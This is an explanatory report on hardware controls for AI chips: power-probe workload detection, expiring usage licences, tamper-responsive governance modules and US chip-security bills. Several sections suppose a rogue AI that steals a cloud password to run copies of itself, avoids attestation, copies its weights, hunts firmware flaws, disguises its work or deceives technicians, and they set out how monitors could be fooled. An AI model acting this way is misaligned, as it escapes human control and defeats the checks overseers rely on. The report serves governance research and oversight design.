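A probe outside the chip avoids that problem. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current sensor around the power cable of one H200, a successor to the H100, and recorded the current for five seconds at a time. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models that were new to it. It recognised training largely by the brief dip in power when the weights are updated.

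Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four disguises, which slowed training by between 28% and 69%. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training hidden by three of them, even when it had not seen that disguise before. It caught only 48% to 88% of the training hidden by the fourth, but at least 98% after the researchers added a rule that looked for the dip. The method requires physical access to each monitored machine, and probably a regulator's permanent presence on the site.

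Both classifiers need examples of training to learn from. The detector in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead learns from declared work. The operator declares what the GPU will do, the verifier records the current during that work, and the detector raises an alarm if the current later differs from that recorded pattern. In tests on one H200, it flagged at least 99.9% of the recorded stretches of hidden training. It also caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared work during a day of monitoring, typically within three seconds.

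The detector raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the GPU was busy for only about half an hour of that time. That is too little data to rule out as many as six false alarms an hour on a busy GPU. Even one every 8.8 hours would mean about 2,700 a day at a site with 1,000 GPUs. Kimpson also used a single very small model, so the test is weak evidence of how the detector would perform in a data centre that serves many large ones.

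An operator could also corrupt the recordings of permitted work that set the detector's alarm threshold. When training made up about 5% of those recordings, the detector missed the best-hidden training completely and raised no alarm on declared work, so the verifier would have no sign that anything was wrong. Kimpson recommends that inspectors witness the recordings and regularly test the detector with work that should trigger it.

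### What would give a rogue AI away

Suppose a rogue AI steals a cloud customer's password and starts a copy of itself on the GPUs the customer rents. The GPUs would pass attestation because they are genuine and their firmware and driver match Nvidia's approved values.

A verifier would need a list of the programs and models approved for those GPUs to notice the intruder. A bank that runs two fixed models could easily write one. A cloud company with thousands of customers, many of whom load new code every day, would have to make every customer declare its work in advance.

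The verifier would also need a reason to query those GPUs. At present the user starts the check, and in this case the rogue AI has taken the user's place. It can't forge the GPU's signature, but it can avoid requesting a report. A cloud company could instead require a report before every job and refuse service if the report failed or never came. The company would need to know which GPU should answer, since an intruder could otherwise forward a valid report from another machine. Without a routine check, somebody would query the GPUs only after another clue, such as an unexpected bill.

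Lastly, the AI's work would have to look different from ordinary use. The classifiers were built to find training, but a rogue AI running copies of itself is doing inference, as many cloud customers routinely do. Kimpson's detector could in principle catch undeclared inference, and it did flag a kind of serving work that was missing from its recordings. But the test never compared different models doing the same kind of work, so nobody knows whether the detector would notice a different model.

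Checking what a chip is running is more likely to work when the permitted work is narrow. On servers reserved for a single model, a hash of the weights would reveal any other model, and a power probe might reveal an undeclared training run. These checks might not help if the approved model were itself the rogue AI, because its weights would still pass the hash check and it could pursue its own goals using the same kind of computation as its assigned work.

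## How would a usage licence that expires stop a chip?

A usage licence can stop a chip because it expires, so the owner has to keep obtaining new licences from an issuer, which in most proposals is a regulator. Location checks and attestation leave the chip running regardless of the results.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* reports that in 2024 Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, divided the mechanism into three parts: the licence, a meter that tracks how much the chip has worked, and a throttle that slows or stops the chip when its allowance runs out. In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) turned this outline into a detailed design, simple enough to deliver as a firmware update without changing the silicon.

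### From licence to shutdown

Petrie's licence is a small file containing one chip's identity, a serial number and a number of clock cycles, which are ticks of the internal clock that paces a processor. His example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last an H100 about six days at a little under two billion cycles a second. The issuer signs the file with a private key, and the chip's firmware contains the matching public key. The issuer has to guard the private key closely, because anyone who stole it could license every chip.

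The chip then goes through a cycle:

1. When it starts up, it looks in its permanent memory for an unused licence.
2. It checks that the licence is for this chip, that the serial number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number, and that the signature is valid.
3. If the licence passes, the chip records the serial number, adds the allowance to its meter and begins work.
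4. The meter counts down as clock cycles pass.
5. At zero, the chip halts and looks for another licence. If it finds none, it shows an error message and refuses to compute.

Checking which chip a licence is for stops an owner from using one licence on thousands of chips. Checking the serial number stops the owner from loading the same file again every week, and checking the signature stops them from editing the file.

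The chip also needs memory that the owner can't rewrite, to record which licences it has used. The H100 appears to have such memory, because it can already refuse outdated firmware, but Petrie guesses that only tens or hundreds of bits are free. If each licence uses up one bit, 100 bits would allow one licence every 18 days over a five-year life, while daily licences over the same period would need about 1,800 bits.

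A chip doesn't need this record if it includes a fresh random number in each licence request, as in a location check. The owner passes the number to the issuer, who signs it along with an allowance. The chip accepts only a signature that covers its latest number, so it rejects old licences.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building this method into small circuits scattered across the chip. Each circuit generates its own random number and performs a simple but essential task, such as routing data, until its allowance reaches zero. He calculates that even after 36 trillion licences, the chance of a new random number matching an earlier one would be about 1 in 10²⁵.

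In the 2025 design, the allowance resets to zero whenever the chip loses power. That would hinder smugglers, who have to unplug a chip to move it. A GPU that left Malaysia with three weeks of allowance would arrive in Shenzhen with none, and someone would have to deceive the issuer to get it working again. The reset would do nothing against a rogue AI using chips in their lawful owner's racks, because nobody would have unplugged them.

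The 2024 design is less strict. A chip that loses power loses the rest of the licence it was using, but any unused licences stay in storage and could be moved with the chip. To address this, Petrie proposes that before sending more licences, the issuer require an attestation report showing that the chip has used its earlier ones.

### Why a missing message works better than an off command

A remote off command would let a chip run normally until someone told it to stop, but the command has to reach the chip, and the owner controls the cables. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* concludes that a licence the issuer can decline to renew is the only reliable kind of remote off switch, because an owner could block any "stop" signal. Petrie gives the same reason, pointing to chips that are in unknown places, shielded from radio signals and disconnected from the internet.

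The licence works like a dead man's switch, such as the pedal that stops a train if the driver lets go. Suppose a smuggled server has ten days of allowance left when the issuer decides to refuse it another licence, and its new owner unplugs the network cable. An off command could not reach the server, but the meter keeps counting without a network, so the chip halts after ten days of running. Unplugging the cable only makes it harder for the owner to get another licence.

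Lawful owners can also use licences on machines with no outside connection, which is why the literature calls the method "offline licensing". Petrie suggests that the operator of an isolated site could email a list of its chips to the regulator and load the licences by hand. If each licence needed a fresh request, someone would also have to carry data out of the site. He estimates this data at about 10 kilobytes in the 2025 design and acknowledges that secure sites may worry about what else could leave with it.

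An off command is faster than an expiring licence when the operator cooperates. Cloud companies already suspend customers' accounts, and Ansari rates this as deployable now. A company that found a rogue AI on its servers could shut the servers down without waiting for a licence to expire. The licence matters when the operator is unwilling to act or has lost control of the machines.

But a licence stops a chip by default only if somebody has to decide to renew it. Petrie expects owners to automate most of their reporting and licence entry. If the issuer's software also approved every routine request, a rogue AI on a stolen cloud account would keep receiving licences until somebody noticed it and refused to issue more. The owner could not block that refusal.

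### How much computing is left after a refusal

A refused chip keeps working until its allowance runs out. For a group of chips, the most computing that can remain is:

computing left ≤ number of chips × speed of each chip × time left on the licences

If an issuer stopped renewing 30-day licences for 10,000 H100s just after a renewal, the chips could still do about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP before the licences expired. This assumes that each chip does an effective 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP a second, about 35% of its peak. The total is 9% of the 10²⁶ FLOP reporting threshold in the revoked US order, and just below the 10²⁵ FLOP at which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. If the issuer stopped renewals at a random moment, the chips could do half as much on average.

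Shorter licences reduce the figure in proportion, but the issuer has to sign more of them:

| Length of licence | Most computing left for 10,000 chips | Share of 10²⁶ FLOP | Licences needed a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 9% | about 120,000 |
| 7 days | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2% | about 520,000 |
| 1 day | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | 0.3% | about 3.7 million |

The figures assume that owners hold no spare licences. An issuer that handed out three 30-day licences at once would leave the owner able to use up to 2.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, well above the European threshold. Yet owners would need spares under Petrie's 2024 design, because every restart wastes the rest of the current licence.

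The formula also counts only the time after the issuer refuses to renew the licence. If investigators took 60 days to discover a diversion, a 30-day licence could give the new owner up to 90 days of use and a one-day licence up to 61. Shortening the licence from 30 days to one would therefore reduce the total by only about a third, and faster detection would help more.

For a rogue AI running copies of itself, how long the chips keep working matters more than the total FLOP. Many large models fit on one eight-GPU server, so 10,000 GPUs could run 1,250 copies. If renewal is refused, those copies could run for up to a month under a 30-day licence, but only up to a day under a one-day licence.

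### What a one-day licence costs in reliability

The licence term limits how long a chip can run without renewal, whether the issuer refuses a user or a breakdown blocks an honest user's renewal. If a cut cable or a fault at the issuer blocked renewals for two days, customers with one-day licences would lose the use of their chips, while most customers with 30-day licences would not notice. Software can renew licences early so that an honest customer always has at least a week left, but that customer could then also keep running for at least a week after a refusal.

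Petrie recommends licences that last for days, to leave time to restore communications by other routes, such as satellite links or storage devices carried to the site.

Rare renewal failures would matter too. If one renewal in 100,000 failed in a way that stopped a chip, an owner of 10,000 chips would see a stoppage about every 300 days with 30-day licences, and every ten days with one-day licences. In a large training run, thousands of chips work in step, so one stopped chip can hold up all the others until the operator replaces or restarts it.

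Restarts are another problem if each chip has to request a new licence every time it powers on. After a power cut, 10,000 chips would send requests at once, and none would work until its licence arrived. An attacker could also stop lawful customers' chips by keeping the issuer offline until their licences expired. A seven-day licence would be a reasonable compromise for ordinary customers, with shorter licences for buyers the issuer has reason to distrust.

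An expired licence could slow a chip instead of stopping it completely. In RAND's version, which Ansari describes, a GPU without a valid licence falls back to 1% of its computing performance. At that rate, 30 days of work would take more than eight years. An honest owner could still use the machine to find out what had gone wrong, but a rogue AI might also keep running slowly. RAND's throttle could instead restrict a single function, such as transfers to memory.

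### Limits by time and limits by work

Petrie chose clock cycles because they closely follow the time a chip spends in use, every AI chip can count them, and he aimed only to switch chips on or off. A chip may also have several clocks, which it could compare to detect tampering.

A licence measured in cycles runs down only while the chip is powered, so a chip with unused licences could spend a year in a warehouse and still work afterwards. A licence that expired on a fixed date would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that kept running without outside power and that the owner could not set back.

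Other proposals would limit how much computing a chip can do. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that a national regulator or treaty body set a FLOP quota for each chip and decide whether to renew the quota based on current risks and the holder's compliance with safety rules. Refusing renewals would act as a "pause button" for large training runs.

The issuer would have to add up the quotas of all the chips on a job, as with meter readings. Training with 10²⁶ FLOP takes 10²² per chip on 10,000 chips, but only 10²¹ per chip on 100,000, so an issuer that looked at each chip separately could approve the whole run without realising it.

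A FLOP quota is also poorly suited to stopping a rogue AI that is already running. When a model produces text, the chip often spends much of its time fetching weights from memory while its arithmetic circuits wait. If the chip did arithmetic at a tenth of the rate it reaches in training, a quota meant to cover a month of training would last ten months. A limit on clock cycles would run out on schedule whatever the chip was doing. Issuers could set both limits to control both training and running models, and the chip would stop at whichever it reached first.

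RAND's list of things to meter also includes energy use and the data moved to memory, between chips, or between a chip and its server's main processor. Heavy traffic between chips, for instance, suggests that the work is spread over many of them. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a proposal for governing AI agents, points out that the licence has to state its budget in a unit the hardware can count. Meters can't measure whether the result of the work was harmful, so a person or an outside body has to judge that before renewing the licence.

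A licence could also be required for some uses and not others. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests requiring one only for very large training runs or for training very capable models. Developers would get it by passing an audit, and the chip would run smaller jobs without one. This would cause ordinary customers far less trouble than licensing every use, but it would not stop a rogue AI that was only running copies of itself.

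### Caps on links and chips in fixed sets

Some proposals would limit how fast a chip can exchange data with other chips, without slowing the chip itself. Training a large model takes thousands of chips that constantly share the adjustments each has calculated for the model's weights. A buyer with slow links could still run trained models but would struggle to train a large one.

RAND proposes a "fixed set", in which the maker would join a certain number of chips into a group called a pod. Each chip would exchange data at full speed only with the others in its pod. One suggested limit, which Ansari traces to a request for comment from the Bureau of Industry and Security, would keep traffic leaving the pod below 1 gigabyte a second. The H100's direct links to its neighbours can carry up to 900 gigabytes a second.

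For a model with 100 billion weights of two bytes each, one full set of adjustments is 200 gigabytes. Sending it takes about 0.2 seconds at 900 gigabytes a second and more than three minutes at 1 gigabyte a second. At the slower speed, a training run with 100,000 such exchanges would wait about 230 days for data to move between pods.

However, developers can exchange adjustments less often. If the pods exchanged them once every hundred steps, the wait would fall to a little over two days, though the model might learn less from each step. Ansari reports that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion weights across continents at ordinary internet speeds. Nobody has published an analysis of which limit would block the most advanced training and still allow legitimate scientific computing. Ansari gives limits built into the chip the lowest of the four grades, "speculative".

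Fixed sets are also awkward to maintain. At the American supercomputing centre's fault rate of 0.45% a year, a pod of 256 chips would lose about one a year. The owner would need a secure way to add a replacement, and smugglers would try to use the same procedure to enlarge the pod.

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* describes a more flexible alternative, an adjustable cap on how many chips can work together. Each chip would check the cryptographic identity of any chip trying to connect to it, and a regulator could raise or lower the number allowed. Encryption could enforce the cap, since chips could not read one another's traffic without keys from the regulator. Nvidia's Blackwell chips already encrypt their direct links, so part of the necessary hardware exists.

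An owner who could block an off command could also block a message lowering the cap. Permission to use the links up to the cap would therefore have to expire unless renewed, as a licence does.

An owner could evade either limit by sending data through the server's main processor instead of the direct links between chips, though this would be slower. The owner could also split the training across clusters and pass averaged adjustments between them through a few chips with their restrictions disabled. A handful of such chips might be enough, whereas an attack on a licence has to succeed on every chip.

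Burga lists fixed sets of chips and slower links, along with licences, as possible export conditions. The limits on links are meant to prevent unauthorised training, but they would do so imperfectly. They would not stop a rogue AI that fits on one server, because all the links it needs are inside the pod.

### Existing licences and prototypes

Companies already sell hardware and software that check for a licence. Intel On Demand, for example, unlocks certain functions of a processor after the customer buys a licence. RAND cited it as a commercial product similar to its own scheme. In 2021 Nvidia restricted cryptocurrency mining on some of its graphics cards. Petrie thinks a licence check would probably be simpler to build than that restriction, because it would not have to detect what the chip was doing.

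Software companies can also license machines that are not connected to the internet. Qualcomm's *Offline Licensing and Installation* explains how a factory computer produces a file that identifies it, which a second, connected computer uses to obtain a licence for the factory computer. F5's *Manage licensing in disconnected (air-gapped) environments* describes a similar exchange for the networking company's F5 Insight product. An administrator carries a signed file back to the isolated system, which then displays an expiry date and the features the customer may use.

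In Petrie's design, a data-centre GPU's licence request would travel in much the same way. But the holder of a smuggled GPU would have far more reason to attack the check than Intel's customers do, because without a licence a $25,000 chip would lose nearly all its value, while Intel's customers lose only some functions.

Nobody appears to have built a usage licence into a working AI chip. Petrie estimated in 2024 that engineers could produce a proof of concept in firmware in three months and a more robust version in six. In April 2026 Ansari still rated off switches built into hardware as "requires R&D".

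Researchers have demonstrated related methods on other hardware. In November 2023 the Future of Life Institute and Mithril Security, a start-up, used the security module of an Intel processor to restrict unauthorised use of an AI model, according to a Wired story that CNAS (2024) excerpted. The processor could still run other models. *WADJET* (2026) comes closer to controlling the hardware. It describes a prototype on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture, in which a gate passes only authorised jobs to the part that does the AI computing. The gate approves each job separately, whereas a usage licence counts down an allowance. Both demonstrations ran on hardware far simpler than a cluster of data-centre GPUs.

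## Can a chip's owner be kept from disabling the controls?

A usage licence can stop a chip only while the meter and the signature check keep working, and both are in the owner's possession. An owner who disabled them could keep using the chip without the issuer's permission. Governance modules are intended to prevent this. The flexHEG design, for example, seals the AI chip and its secure processor inside one protective case.

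David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, came up with the concept of flexible hardware-enabled guarantees. He and his co-authors set out a first design in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024). ARIA, a British government agency that funds ambitious research, then commissioned a three-part series, published in 2025. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives an overview, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) covers the engineering, and the third part covers international treaties.

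### The processor, the case and the response

All instructions and data going to or from the AI chip pass through a component called an interlock, which the secure processor monitors. The processor therefore doesn't have to rely on what the AI chip reports about itself. It can block instructions for a job that breaks a rule, and it can encrypt whatever leaves the case so that another chip can read the data only if the processor gives that chip the key.

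The processor could be much smaller than the AI chip. One of its tasks would be to repeat a sample of the chip's calculations to check that the chip is doing the work its operator declared. Petrie and Aarne suggest making it powerful enough to redo the work of one of the 192 main computing units on a Blackwell chip, about half a per cent of the total. Experts can examine a small design more thoroughly than a whole GPU, and the maker could publish it without giving away the GPU's trade secrets. A suspicious government could compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen processors to look for back doors.

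Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's direct links to other GPUs would take about 3% of the chip's computing power, and encrypting all traffic to its memory would take about 11%. Ansari says nobody has published an estimate of how much a chip would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through a secure processor.

Engineers could build the interlock into the AI chip, place it beside the chip, or put it in the network card that connects a server to other servers. The network card is the easiest option for outsiders, who could also fit it to chips already sold, but an interlock there could monitor less of the chips' activity. A model running on one eight-GPU server communicates mostly over the direct links between those GPUs, which bypass the network card. To monitor that work, the interlock would have to read the chips' memory through the server, and Petrie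 and Aarne list the reliability of such readings as an open question.

The case encloses the chip, its memory and the secure processor. A mesh of fine wires runs through the walls, and sensors continuously measure its electrical properties, which change if someone cuts or drills into it. Other sensors watch for abnormal temperature, voltage or radiation. A battery keeps the sensors working when the chip is unplugged, and the system treats a dead battery as a break-in.

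When the sensors detect a break-in, the module erases its keys. This protects any secrets inside and leaves the module unable to sign statements or decrypt data, but the AI chip might still compute. A module that enforces rules therefore also has to disable the chip.

The preferred method in the 2024 design is antifuses, tiny switches that can change state only once. If someone broke into the chip, thousands or millions of them scattered across it would stop its circuits from working. The chip's maker would have to design them in from the start. A simpler method, which engineers could add without redesigning the chip, uses capacitors that release a damaging voltage into it. A third, more experimental method uses a reactive material to burn the chip, which raises safety concerns.

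The designers keep the self-destruct mechanism separate from the secure processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Otherwise, an attacker who hacked the processors could destroy thousands of chips at once. The separation also means that a government couldn't use the mechanism against a rogue AI on a distant server, and would have to rely on the processor's rules or on a permission that expires.

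### Rules and updates

An owner could use the module only to prove facts to others, such as how much computing went into a model. Or the secure processor could enforce rules, for example by not operating outside a permitted area, or by halting a large training run until the developer has tested the model for dangerous abilities.

Petrie and Aarne give the most detailed explanation of how a limit on training would work. Each secure processor keeps a list of how many FLOP each chip has contributed to the data it holds. When a chip sends results to another chip, it sends the list too, and the receiving processor merges that list with its own. If the total exceeds the limit, the processors block the work. The chips therefore add up the total themselves, which a regulator would have to do if each chip were metered separately.

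A list is necessary because a single running total would count some work twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. The first chip would add the incoming total of 3,000 to its own 2,000 and record 5,000, although the two chips performed only 3,000. A list covering a million chips would take up about 30 megabytes, while chips exchange gigabytes in training.

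An operator might try to evade the limit by stopping just below it, exporting the half-trained model and loading it again as if it were new data. The proposed remedy is to delay the use of outside data by about three months unless an auditor has checked its origin. Petrie and Aarne calculate that, with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, reaching 10²⁷ in stages would take at least 30 months. Honest developers would also have to choose between an audit and a delay for their own new data, except in small amounts.

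The module could also encrypt a model's weights before they leave the case, so that only approved chips could decrypt them. A rogue AI that copied its weights to an unapproved server could not run them there. This would protect only models that developers had kept on such chips from the start, and the AI could still misuse the approved chips.

The processor can't determine what anyone does with the result. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* gives the example of a model searching software for security holes, which does the same work whether the user wants to repair the holes or exploit them.

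The secure processor accepts new firmware so that regulators can change the rules as AI develops. An update would need signatures from a set number of parties, say five out of seven, though a minor adjustment could need fewer than a complete rewrite. Since an owner could refuse to install a stricter rule, the processor would block the chip if it went too long without an update, as it would if the chip's licence expired. The suggested limit is three months, so an unwilling owner could delay a new rule for that long.

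Owners might fear that each update would restrict them more than the last. Petrie and colleagues suggest letting every chip return to a simple, permanent set of rules, such as a cap on how many chips can work together. But if someone found a security hole in the permanent version, nobody could patch it without the owners' cooperation.

### How confident the designers are

The designers say they are confident that some version of flexHEG is technically feasible, but much less sure how secure it would be. The 2024 report said it was unclear whether states could break into the best existing enclosures. By 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought that states probably could, and that the cost per device was difficult to estimate. They had become more pessimistic about protection against an owner who opens the device, which is what separates flexHEG from a firmware licence.

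They also gave up part of Dalrymple's original idea. He had imagined chips that enforced agreed rules by themselves, so that no authority would need to know who owned them or where they were. That would require almost flawless software and physical protection, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* argues that nobody could justify trusting a technology that much before it had been widely used. The module would reduce the need for physical inspections, but early versions would probably still require occasional ones, and inspectors would need a register of the chips' owners and locations.

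The 2024 report mentions an effort to build a proof of concept from ordinary parts, but the proof of concept was not meant to meet all the security requirements. Another prototype monitors a chip's power use. Neither shows that a sealed, fully working module can withstand a determined owner's attempts to disable it.

### Evidence, resistance and response

Engineers distinguish three kinds of protection against tampering. Tamper evidence shows afterwards that someone has opened a device. Tamper resistance makes a device harder to break into, using measures such as a strong case or security circuits buried deep inside the chip. Tamper response detects a break-in as it happens and acts before the intruder can use what is inside.

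Nuclear inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) rely heavily on tamper evidence. They put seals on containers of nuclear material, install cameras and return later to check them. A broken seal shows that somebody has opened the container, though the seal doesn't keep anyone out. Petrie and Aarne note that people can apparently defeat some seals from the Cold War. They think it would still be difficult to defeat the seals on a large share of the chips in a data centre without being noticed.

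Ansari argues that governments should aim for tamper evidence like the IAEA's on AI chips, because absolute protection is unrealistic. This makes sense for a company that lets inspectors in and would suffer if they found a broken seal. But a seal is no use on a smuggled chip that no inspector will see again, so a chip at risk of diversion also needs a tamper response.

Banks have used tamper response for decades. They keep the keys that protect card payments in hardware security modules, which erase the keys if someone breaks in. The US government grades such devices under a standard called FIPS 140-3:

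| Level | Physical protection the standard asks for |
|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary commercial-grade parts |
| 2 | Evidence of tampering, such as seals or coatings |
| 3 | A stronger case, and erasure of keys if someone opens a cover |
| 4 | Detection of a break-in from any direction, followed by erasure of keys |

Petrie and Aarne found four devices on sale with the top rating, made by IBM and a smaller company, Private Machines. They knew of no publicly reported break of any of the four. But neither company publishes much about how its protection works, so outsiders can't easily judge it. Attackers have defeated the protections on other commercial chips and security devices.

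In another design, the processor measures tiny irregularities in the wires of the case and calculates a secret key from them. If someone breaks the case, the measurements change and the key is lost. This design needs no battery, but the calculation can take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks.

A chip that loses its key can keep computing unless it needs the key for something essential, such as decrypting its firmware. If the key decrypts the firmware, one employee of the chip's maker could undo the protection on every chip of that type by leaking an unencrypted copy.

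### Why AI chips are harder to protect

A bank's security module does a modest amount of arithmetic and produces little heat, while Nvidia's B200 produces up to 1,200 watts. That heat has to leave the case, and anything that lets it out may also let an intruder in. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* lists this conflict among the problems that still need research.

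A solid metal wall is one way to let heat out. Petrie and colleagues considered a copper wall 2 cm thick carrying 700 watts, the output of an H100. The temperature difference across the wall is:

difference = power × thickness ÷ (area of the chip × conductivity of copper)

For an 820-square-millimetre chip, this comes to about 42°C, so the chip would reach 62°C if the outside of the wall were at 20°C. A GPU can run at that temperature. But the calculation assumes plain copper, and a layer of sensor wires and insulation would conduct heat less well. The wall could be thinner, or the case could enclose the cooling equipment too.

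A case that encloses the cooling equipment has to let air or liquid through. The designers suggest passing air through a metal foam with no straight path to the chip. For liquid cooling, the case could contain a closed loop that passes its heat to a second loop outside. They have not published a full thermal design for either approach.

Another difficulty is deciding how many chips each case should hold. A case around a whole server or rack would be quicker to design because it needs fewer changes to the chips. But an intruder who defeated that one case could reach every chip inside, and its larger surface has more places for a flaw.

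Larger cases also make repairs harder. At the fault rate of 0.45% a year that the American supercomputing centre recorded, a sealed rack of 72 GPUs would have about an 80% chance of at least one failure in five years. Hardware may fail more often in large training runs. Meta counted 466 interruptions in 54 days while training Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s, and traced 78% of the unexpected ones to hardware.

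Operators could include spare chips in each case and leave the broken ones inside. If each case held only one chip, they could replace a faulty unit much as they do now. Any procedure that let a technician open and close a case would also need protection, since an owner could pose as the technician.

A false alarm from a sensor could also destroy a chip. If one chip in 1,000 self-destructed by mistake each year, an operator with 100,000 chips would lose 100 a year, worth about $3 million at $30,000 each. GPUs heat up and cool down a lot in normal use, which makes it harder to set the sensors to ignore harmless changes. Making the sensors less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would also make the chip easier to break into.

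The greatest difference from a bank's security module is that a governance module guards against its own owner, who can keep it for years in a private building and buy more to practise on. A bank wants its module to work because it protects against thieves and dishonest staff.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish owners who would cheat only in secret from those who would cheat openly. Evidence of tampering deters only the first group. A company hiding its cheating would probably confine it to a few trusted employees for fear of whistleblowers, though dozens of Volkswagen employees worked on the software that cheated emissions tests. A state could secretly assign hundreds of specialists to the work, or thousands if it had openly abandoned a treaty.

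Current AI chips are far less secure than they need to be against these threats. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that existing chips may not be secure against well-resourced states.

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, expect that owners will be able to get round technical checks, whether built into chips or attached to them, until research makes substantial progress. They say tamper-proof server enclosures still need to be designed. They would combine the technical checks with whistleblower programmes, interviews and intelligence work, which need no new hardware.

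The record of today's security features may also be a poor guide to how well they would work as controls on AI. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* points out that using existing components this way would make them much more of a target.

### One flaw for every chip, or one break-in at a time

The designers don't claim that flexHEG has to withstand every attack. Petrie and Aarne argue that it is secure enough if breaking the rules would cost most owners more than they would gain. Whether it passes that test depends on how the cost of an attack grows with the number of chips:

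total cost = cost of finding a method + (number of chips × cost of using it on each one)

A software flaw can make the second part almost zero. Chips of the same model run the same firmware, so an owner could exploit one flaw across a whole data centre. If finding the flaw cost $10 million, that would be $1,000 a chip for an owner with 10,000 chips and $100 a chip for one with 100,000. Someone who stole the keys for signing updates could do similar damage, which is one reason to require signatures from several parties.

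An owner has to repeat a physical attack on each chip. If a reliable method cost $5,000 per chip, disabling the controls on 10,000 chips would cost $50 million. If each attack took a technician four hours, the work would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 people working for a year.

Those 10,000 chips would be worth about $300 million at $30,000 each, so the owner would spend $50 million to regain the use of hardware worth six times as much. Having to repeat the attack on every chip doesn't protect the controls if each attack is cheap. To deter a buyer on price alone, attacking a chip would have to cost about as much as the chip is worth. The $5,000 is only an illustration, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of the real cost for any AI chip.

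A self-destruct mechanism changes the sum, because some attempts would ruin the chip. For a buyer who plans to break the controls, the cost of each working chip is:

(price of a chip + cost of the attack) ÷ share of attacks that succeed

If one attempt in three destroyed the chip, each working chip would cost $35,000 ÷ ⅔, or $52,500, which is 75% more than its normal price. For an owner whose licences had already run out, the chips would be useless anyway and the money already spent, so each working chip would cost only another $7,500. The self-destruct mechanism would discourage people from buying chips to break into them, but would do less to stop someone who already had a warehouse full of blocked ones.

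The cost per chip also matters less to someone who needs only a few. At $5,000 per chip, disabling the controls on the eight GPUs in one server would cost $40,000, a small sum for a criminal group, let alone a state. An attacker might need to successfully attack only one chip to steal a model's weights.

Ansari compares flexHEG, which puts a secure processor in its own case, with Petrie's small circuits scattered across the chip. The secure processor is easier to harden, but all the protection depends on it. An attacker would have to deal with thousands of the scattered circuits, though no single boundary protects them. Both arrangements are vulnerable to a mistake in the logic, which would be present in every circuit or every secure processor of the same design.

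Engineers can reduce the risk of such mistakes by keeping the code short and by using formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program behaves as its specification requires. Petrie and Aarne report that Nvidia appears to have formally verified security code on some of the small processors inside its GPUs. A proof doesn't help if the specification is wrong, for example if the rule for recognising large training runs misses some of them.

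Software flaws are easier to repair than weaknesses in the case, which are permanent unless someone recalls the hardware. The parties that sign updates can send a patch to every chip, and the update deadline pushes owners to install it. However, a chip already running altered firmware might not enforce the deadline.

### A bench or a network connection

Someone with the chip on a workbench can open the case, measure its electrical signals, freeze it, disconnect its battery or practise on spare units. A rogue AI that has broken into a cloud account can only send the machine data and instructions.

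Such an AI could try some of the attacks that Petrie and Aarne list. It could look for flaws in the firmware, disguise its work so that the rules misclassified it, or try to steal the keys that authorise licences and updates. It couldn't carry out the listed attacks that involve tampering with the hardware or secretly wiring clusters together.

The sealed case would therefore add little against an AI with only remote access. A firmware licence without the case could be enough against such an AI if the code and signing keys were secure, though a well-equipped smuggler might defeat it. A separate secure processor would still help, because it runs much less code than a whole GPU and so gives an intruder less to attack.

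Lacking physical access to the chips does not make a remote AI easier to stop than a human owner. It would be limited to software attacks, but these can disable the controls on every chip at once. If it were good at finding security holes, it could set many copies of itself to work on the same firmware. It might also pay a technician to work on the hardware, or deceive one into doing so, and would then have the same options as a human owner.

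## What would US bills and rules require, and what does Nvidia already do?

The Chip Security Act, which its sponsors have rewritten several times since May 2025, comes closest of any US bill to requiring any of these controls. It is meant to detect diversion. None of the versions published between May 2025 and June 2026 would require a usage licence or a governance module, and the later ones would let exporters rely on visits to data centres instead of on the chips themselves.

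### Four versions of one bill

Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) on 8 May 2025. As introduced, the bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification on every covered product. These were chips and computers listed in the export rules under codes 3A090 and 4A090, and a few related or similar codes. The "chip security mechanism" could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure, but the product had to be "outfitted with" it before export.

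Two months later, a replacement text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), doubled the deadline to one year. It gave examples of mechanisms: periodic on-site audits, periodic certification by an American-headquartered company that keeps control of the chips, and location checks using a trusted landmark server. It also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which allows an exporter to secure a chip by promising audits, even though audits can't be built into the chip.

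The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a further version by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to *UNANIMOUS*, from the Office of Congressman Bill Huizenga. Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, leads the bill in the House with Foster. In June he proposed adding it to the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act. His amendment, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), is the most detailed of the four versions.

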